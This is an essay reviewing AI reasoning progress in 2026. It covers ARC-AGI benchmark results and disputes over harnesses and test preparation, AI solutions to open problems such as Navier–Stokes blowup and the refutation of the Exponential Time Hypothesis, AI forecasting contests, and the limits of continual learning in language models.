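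Scores on ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar course. After o3 scored 3%, a sceptical forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, recommended the ARC-AGI leaderboards as the best available measure of progress towards AGI. Progress by that measure was then very fast. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

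### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize studied 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations. In one game, Opus learned by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations might be Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

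The most damaging habit was relying on a theory because it had worked once. In the game ka59, where the player has to push shapes into matching places, Opus guessed wrongly that a click would teleport its character. The first level was simple enough for Opus to win anyway, in 37 moves, and it then spent the second level clicking on targets. This resembles the confirmation bias in Numberwang, except that here a lucky success strengthened the wrong guess.

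These look like failures of reasoning, and some probably were. But the models were also playing with very little memory.

### What the adapter changes

When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

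The provider adapter gives a model these same features in whatever form its developer offers them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. Across these levels, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, and most of the gain must have come from better handling of the history.

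OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A reasonable argument for this reading is that deciding what to write down is part of solving an unfamiliar problem, and the standard harness leaves that decision to the model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

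The argument for the adapter is that people keep their train of thought from one move to the next. A person who lost it after every move and had only a few notes to go on would also play badly, but that wouldn't mean they couldn't reason. ARC Prize originally objected mainly to harnesses with built-in strategies for the games. In its early tests, a harness that had been developed at Duke University using three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The adapter contains no strategies, only the kind of memory management that OpenAI already uses in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex.

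GPT-5.6 Sol's results also count against the headline's claim. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings, and on easier games, so the newer model must account for most of the difference between that score and 99.9%. Even Astra's standard score, 62.7% on the hidden games, is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public ones.

The adapter score is a better guide to what a deployed system can do, since developers will not deliberately remove its memory. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and it can reverse the order given by the adapter scores. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

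Other harnesses add tools as well as memory. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against everything that has happened so far, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before making a move. With GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% in the official test, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% on the same games with GPT-5.6 Sol and a similar method. Whenever the program's prediction differs from the next screen, the agent has to revise the program.

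These results come from public games, which harness designers can study, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. *Executable World Models* also reports that earlier versions of its harness could leak information to the agent, and that the current version closes the known leaks. Still, the gap between 0.4% and 58.1% is probably too large for easier games to explain. GPT-5.5 could discover the rules of many games when it was made to write down its theory and test it, which it seldom did otherwise.

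### How Astra plays

In the standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation it invented during play. In the game s5i5, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded which screen coordinates operated which control, or the player's position and direction. Other models do something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

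With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that performance was close to all or nothing. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it uses about as few actions as a person.

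This matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game a player needed. It is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something new from little practice. But the comparison favours the model in some ways. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and a person may find it easier to try a move than to work out what would happen. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they used, so they had little reason to use fewer. Chollet's definition also requires adjusting for the player's prior knowledge and practice, which for Astra includes an unknown amount of practice with grids and games.

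ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code, and Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then separate programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this result reflects the model and its tools together.

### Symbols and hybrids

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, found Astra's notation "*extraordinarily* vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) points out that he had campaigned for nearly a decade for symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. He called the system impressive, but thought the key question was how robustly it can build such models. He expected it to do best in fields where answers can be checked automatically, and to have many problems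 with open-ended real-world tasks.

The notes support Marcus's view that explicit symbols help with problems like these. They give less support to his claim that developers must add separate symbolic machinery, since in the standard harness the notes are ordinary text that the model writes and later reads. OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so it could contain such machinery. But a model that invents a notation when it needs one is closer to what believers in LLMs predicted than to what their critics predicted.

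Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's example grids. It makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-written detectors for features such as shapes. AlexNot scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard.

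That is good evidence that the two approaches solve different puzzles. Leading language models now score three times as high, so the main arguments for this kind of hybrid are its lower cost and the fact that a person can read every step of its reasoning.

### Systems that run offline

ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access when it evaluates competition entries, so contestants can't use models such as GPT or Claude. They must also publish their code to win, and their hardware and time are limited. Even so, Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

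Such a system can adapt by continuing to train during the test. NVARC did this with a 4-billion-weight model already trained on artificially generated puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the example grids from the training and test puzzles but not the test answers. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

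Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 track have also used language models that learn a game without changing their weights. At the end of June, ARC Prize awarded first place to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs. It gives a language model with 27 billion weights a live Python session in which it can examine the screen as data, run code and make moves. The Duck deletes the oldest messages so that the model can keep playing indefinitely. Tufa found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and that most of the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the screen as an image as well as text.

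Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that keeps better records. It makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code to files. It can still use these files after the model's context fills up and it has to start a new one. The underlying model has 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card for the games. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.2% for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% for ARC-AGI-3.

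These scores are roughly level with those of frontier models in the standard harness, although the sets of games differ. Compressed open models are surely less capable in general than GPT-6.2 Astra, but contestants had months to build and tune their systems for this one format, and the systems can run code and keep files. The scores show how much a good method of recording and testing guesses can help in these games, and how much preparing for the format can help.

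According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, about twelve times o3's score in May 2025. The model would be useless for almost anything else, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is very weak evidence of general reasoning.

### Practice for the test

Developers of frontier models may have trained their models for the format too. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of the rules the hidden test uses. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this has happened with the first two versions, on purpose or by accident. Its best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's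 reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC-AGI.

This proves familiarity with the format, but not knowledge of the rule behind each hidden puzzle. So by 2026 the puzzles were new problems in a domain that was no longer new.

High scores on the grids also don't guarantee success in the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same tests in November. A model would produce this pattern if it had trained mainly on grids, or if it couldn't retain its plans between moves.

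The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make it hard to train for by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. This seems to have had some effect, since one of the June prizewinners found that results on the public games were a poor predictor of leaderboard scores. But it can't stop a developer from generating thousands of new games and training on those. ARC Prize says it wants to report scores for models that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect a closed model's training data.

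No public evidence shows whether OpenAI trained Astra this way. GPT-5.5's results are easier to interpret. It played so badly in the official test that heavy practice on such games seems unlikely, yet it learned the rules of many of the games when it had to write those rules as code.

The same paper claims more broadly that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it from training and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of the field. If so, we could infer little from Astra's success about fields where either is missing. The games are compatible with this claim, since the training text is full of grids, mazes and keys, and each new screen shows exactly whether a prediction was right.

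The contrast with people is overstated, however. Wason's card task showed that people reason better about familiar material. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3. Like the LLMs, they drew analogies with familiar things and sometimes guessed how a mechanism worked before triggering it. GPT-5.5's mistake was choosing a poor analogy, Breakout, rather than using an analogy at all.

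### Small, exact worlds

The games are also much tidier than most situations forecasters care about. ARC Prize lists their deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals as a limitation. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single failed prediction proves a theory wrong. That suits a system that writes its theory as a program. A laboratory experiment, however, can fail because the theory is false or because someone contaminated a sample, and a scientist may need to repeat it many times to find out which. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* adds that many of the games' rules are visible in nearby changes on the screen. It suggests games whose mechanisms contradict ordinary expectations, and worlds too large to model exactly, where a player would have to decide what to ignore.

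Cost is a smaller worry. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. The higher cost counts against Astra under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire skills as efficiently as people do. But it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason, and a laboratory that wanted an AI researcher would be unlikely to object to paying $340 for an important task.

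When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, but also called the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". In 2024, Chollet asked for a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to something truly new. Astra's result almost certainly counts towards that, but how much depends on the model's training data, which only OpenAI knows.

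The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The most informative scores will be the first-day scores of models that developers finished before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format. Leading models took about five years to do well on the first version, sixteen months on the second and under six months on the third. Better general reasoning and quicker preparation by developers would both shorten these delays, but only better reasoning could produce a high score on release day.

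## Problems no one had solved: mathematics, physics and forecasting

Developers can train a model on thousands of practice puzzles, but an open problem has no known solution to train on. If a model solves an open problem, its methods may still have come from its training data, because a new proof can consist entirely of old techniques. Whether such a proof counts as reasoning depends on the definition. It would satisfy Chollet, who asked for a system that assembles a new program from old pieces when none of its stored programs fits. A sceptic could set a stricter standard by requiring an idea with no precedent, but that would also exclude most published mathematics.

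The problem also has to be unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, replied within days that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, as Live in the Future recounts.

### The challenge to name one insight

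Earlier that year, the forum post *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* had challenged readers to give an example. The challenge was fair because a system that has read so much and can reason should sometimes notice a connection that people have missed.

Better evidence came in February 2026 from First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that experts had written and solved. At least a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five of the model's proofs were likely correct. Another proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

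In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős. He proposed about 80 years ago that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the count exceeds this growth by a power of *n*, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself".

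The proof used known tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this kind of problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Finding a productive new use for old tools is still an insight in the ordinary sense of the word, so this result meets the 2025 challenge.

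Part of the explanation may be that people weren't looking. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks that belief in the conjecture limited people's progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people away, and he expects LLMs to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If they are right, a problem's age is a poor measure of how much reasoning its solution took.

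### Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents

OpenAI's best-known result is about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid of constant density moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B are to prove that it must if no outside force acts. Versions C and D are to prove that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

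Breakdown is hard to produce because the force must stay smooth. If any force were allowed, a mathematician could choose a motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force would usually become infinite too. Keeping the force smooth requires a motion in which the equation's other terms become huge but cancel almost exactly.

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a strategy for this that combines infinitely many layers of motion, each finer than the last. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, with hardly any effect in the other direction, so each new layer takes over at just the right time for the next. By 2023 the two mathematicians had produced a breakdown, or "blowup", in a version of the Euler equations, which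 describe a fluid without viscosity. But the force they used was rough, because infinitely many smooth layers can add up to something that isn't smooth. For example, if each ripple is half as high and a quarter as wide as the one before, the total height stays finite but the slopes double with each ripple.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this strategy with the help of several LLMs. In August 2026, after most of a year of slow progress, they got a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A rumour about their work reached OpenAI, which started its own attempt on 1 September.

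According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave an internal model every open Millennium problem and some easier ones, and ran it as groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful partial results and share them.

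After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. The Navier–Stokes effort had used about 130 billion output tokens. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

People therefore chose the problem, supplied an easier one as a stepping stone and decided when to concentrate on it, much as a good research supervisor does for a student. But the agents produced the partial results that staff passed around, so by OpenAI's account the new mathematics was also the agents' work.

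Mathematicians disagree about who deserves credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work he and Alpöge did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

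Even if it did, the agents had no complete proof to copy, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. But access to their drafts could have made the remaining step much shorter, and the rumour alone encouraged OpenAI to spend heavily on these problems.

Scientific American explains that OpenAI's proof also relies on the force *f*, which most experts leave out because they assume it makes no difference. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without a force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the expected routes. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

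### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Another AI result from 2026 took far less computation. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", each about three variables. The question is whether any choice of true and false values meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that the steps needed must grow exponentially with *n*, meaning that for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

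In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is at most a constant times

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. But it shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It therefore changes the theory but doesn't help solve real 3-SAT problems.

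Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents each produced about as much text on average. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper cites 92 earlier works, so Claude had plenty of existing mathematics to build on.

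Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. This is good evidence that the refutation contained an idea people could understand and use. The two companies also report that their models found similar results independently, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

### What the models haven't solved

These famous successes come from a much larger number of attempts. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. They include a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with the previous best of about *n*^2.37. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,000. That is still a remarkable success rate on open problems, but a research manager couldn't count on the AI to solve any particular one.

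Many of the best-known results are constructions. One algorithm is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and one flow can show that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that gives a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Proving that something never happens is often harder, because the proof has to cover every case.

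In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where certain functions in number theory can equal zero. The proof is an enormous file in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Tao reports that, on a very early reading, the proof appears to make full use of modern work on the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects number theory with the mathematics of symmetry. If that reading is right, the proof builds heavily on existing ideas.

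P versus NP may be different. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most experts believe the answer is no. Proving that requires showing that no efficient algorithm solves at least one such problem. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody has a good approach, and compares pointing LLMs at the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

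Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he has underestimated AI before. In 2022, he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he did not imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years. He still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

A commenter on Fortnow's December post objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, once looked as hopeless as P versus NP because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it. If AI can soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, the commenter argued, it might settle P versus NP as well. But this assumes that AI can invent techniques as well as apply them, which Fortnow doubts.

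### Unpublished answers and future events

An answer can also be missing from the training data because no one has published it. Suppose a physicist gives a model a set of long calculations with unpublished results, and the model gets nearly all of them right. It can't have copied the answers, so this would be strong evidence that it can calculate reliably in a known field.

It would be weaker evidence that the model could do the physicist's job, because the physicist has already decided what to calculate and made sure there is a definite answer. In research, that can be most of the work.

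In forecasting, nobody knows the answer when the model responds. In September 2026, according to the news agency AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by about 20 points per question.

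Metaculus has often scored such comparisons as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did.

Unlike mathematicians, forecasters work from incomplete evidence, and a good forecast can look wrong afterwards. A bot can't have memorised the outcome, but many questions are new instances of familiar kinds, such as whether a bill will pass or a price will rise. A bot can make a good start on those by looking up how often similar things have happened. Forecasting contests are therefore better evidence of sound judgement under uncertainty than of reasoning in a new domain.

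### Fields where answers are hard to check

Most of these results come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, which suit LLMs unusually well. Their training data contains a huge amount of both, and a computer can check many of the answers. Developers can use those checks to reward correct answers during training, and after training, a system can use them to choose among its own attempts.

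If one attempt in 1,000 at a problem is correct, 10,000 attempts will contain about ten correct answers. A system with a proof checker can pick them out, so it is nearly certain to solve the problem even though each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success. Without a checker, someone has to find the correct answers among about 9,990 wrong ones that may look just as convincing.

The Navier–Stokes search probably didn't work entirely this way. The agents found their proof first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. So the agents probably judged many of the steps themselves as they decided which ideas to pursue over several days. But they may have learned that judgement in training, from checkable problems. Such judgement can fail, as OpenAI's misplaced confidence in one of its First Proof solutions shows.

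A forecasting bot also has to answer without a way to check its answer, although its developer can train it on thousands of past questions whose outcomes are known. Its success is therefore some evidence that models can answer well without a checker. We can't infer from it how they would do in a field such as long-term political strategy, where there are few comparable cases and people disagree for decades about whether a decision was right. Progress in such fields is also hard to measure without a clear check.

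Mathematics includes some work of this kind. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is clear or leads to further results. On 3 September, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer itself has little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know well what their computer models can do. Tao had hoped that AI would solve the problem in a way that led to further progress.

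The results so far give some support to this worry. Buckmaster called the first LLM-generated Euler proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Tao, their later proof without a force is technically readable but still needs professional rewriting. People wrote the simpler versions of the 3-SAT result. So within mathematics, AI has done best at the part a computer can check. Developers may not have trained models much on explanation, but that also fits the worry, since a clear explanation is harder to reward automatically than a correct proof.

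An open problem can also lie in a domain the model already knows. The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century, and the agents could read the papers about them. Invented worlds are closer to a new domain, and results there have been less even. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five hidden rules of a virtual chemistry but no more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics.

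The proofs are excellent evidence that models can reason carefully, because a single false step can ruin a long argument. They also show that models can combine known ideas in ways that experts had missed, which is enough for a great deal of research. They are much weaker evidence that a model could master a field with no textbooks, where it would have to build its own knowledge from experience and remember it.

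## Learning during a task and after it

A person who enters an unfamiliar field usually keeps improving for months. A language model can improve during a session, but the next session normally starts from the same weights as the last. The sceptical hypothesis that best survives the results of 2026 is that models reason well about a problem while they work on it but don't keep what they learn, so they can't build up expertise in a field that their training left out.

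High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute this, because a player can forget each game when it ends. The famous proofs don't refute it either, because they built on knowledge that mathematicians had already written down. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. A model has vast knowledge in its weights and can take in hundreds of pages of new text, but nothing moves the new material into the weights.

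### An agent learns to edit a podcast

Suppose an AI agent starts editing a podcast. It has learned how editing software works, but not what this host and audience like. During the first week, the host corrects its cuts. What the agent retains in the second week depends on where those corrections were stored.

What a model learns during a task first goes into its context window, the text it can read at once. It influences the model's later work in that session, but the weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weight learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Patel objected that users see models get worse as the window fills up. Amodei attributed this to training on shorter texts than the model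 later has to handle, which he considers an engineering problem. Even if that problem were solved, the context window would still be empty at the start of each new session.

The agent can save some of the corrections by writing notes. Short notes, such as "leave a pause after jokes", go into every later session, and longer documents stay on disk until the agent looks them up. Coding agents already work this way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that writing useful notes is harder than it looks because the agent has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know, and the copy has to recognise when a note applies. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 tended to bring up saved notes in conversations where they were irrelevant. An agent with the same habit that edits podcasts might apply the note about jokes to an interview about a bereavement.

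Compaction lets a session continue after the window fills up, but its summaries tend to omit the reasons for decisions. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel complained that Claude Code often undid improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them. The podcast agent's summary might record that the introduction lasts 40 seconds but omit that listeners had switched off during a longer one.

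Test-time training changes a model's weights for the task at hand, often in a small add-on called an adapter. The agent could train on a hundred old recordings and their final cuts before it edits the next episode. This can capture preferences that nobody has put into words, but it takes time and needs good examples. In February 2026 Sakana AI released Doc-to-LoRA, which removes much of the wait by using a second network to read a document and produce the adapter, without a separate training run for each document. An adapter's small size still limits how much it can hold.

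Finally, the agent could train its main weights every night on the day's corrections. This is the closest to how a human editor learns, and the hardest to do well.

### What goes wrong when the weights change

Training on a new task changes weights that older skills depend on, so a podcast agent that trained only on this show's cuts might get worse at writing subtitles. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on mathematics made a model much worse at following instructions, but reinforcement learning on the same problems did not. Earlier training can also make a network worse at learning later tasks, which is called loss of plasticity.

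*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers exaggerated both problems by studying small networks. Developers train large models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. In a wider network, the changes that different tasks require overlap less. Old knowledge also often survives inside a network that seems to have forgotten it, and retraining the output layers can bring it back. According to the essay, a larger weakness is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another one quickly, but language models benefit less than one would expect from what they have already learned.

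An agent also has trouble telling what it should learn from its work. If the host says "fine" to the agent's cut, the cut may be good or the host may be in a hurry. Training on every session can do as much harm as good, and a day's work provides very little data.

Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once from the same weights. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but a single user with a personal version might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Adapters would reduce the cost because many users could share the main weights.

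### How much practice a learner needs

All of these methods would be more useful if models learned more from each example, a quality called sample efficiency. Researchers measure it by counting the examples, attempts or words a learner needs to reach a given level. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 220 million by the age of 20, while developers train models on trillions of tokens. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

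Amodei thinks pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning, because a model starts from random weights, without the structure that evolution gives a baby's brain. He places in-context learning between short-term and long-term human learning.

This helps to explain why pretraining needs so much text, but it is only weak evidence about how quickly a trained model can learn a job. People didn't evolve to know tax law, yet they learn it from far less text than a model reads. For an unfamiliar job, it makes more sense to compare a pretrained model with an adult who is also new to the job. The model may even learn faster over short periods, since GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But people played those games in 90-minute sessions, and a job lasts for months.

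In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use about 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people while using only as much computing as a brain, developers could produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. They haven't, so either their methods learn less from each example or human-like efficiency requires more computing on their hardware. Greenblatt expects companies to make up for much of this with more data and practice, because they can train a model once and run many copies.

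### Patel's saxophone students

In an essay, Patel imagines a music school where each student tries the saxophone once and leaves after the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next beginner. However good the instructions get, nobody will learn to play Charlie Parker from them. Patel thinks users of LLMs have to teach them this way. Patel rated the models "5/10" at jobs such as choosing clips from a transcript, but still hired people because, unlike the models, people got better at the work. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily and quickly as a person.

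One reply is that long contexts and saved notes may be enough in practice. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of an agent with a context window of a million tokens, half reserved for the current task and half for notes. If the agent does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each, the notes fill their half in 50 days. If it saves only 1,000 tokens a day in total, they take 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. People need to store memories in their brains because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, but a model can hold much more in its context.

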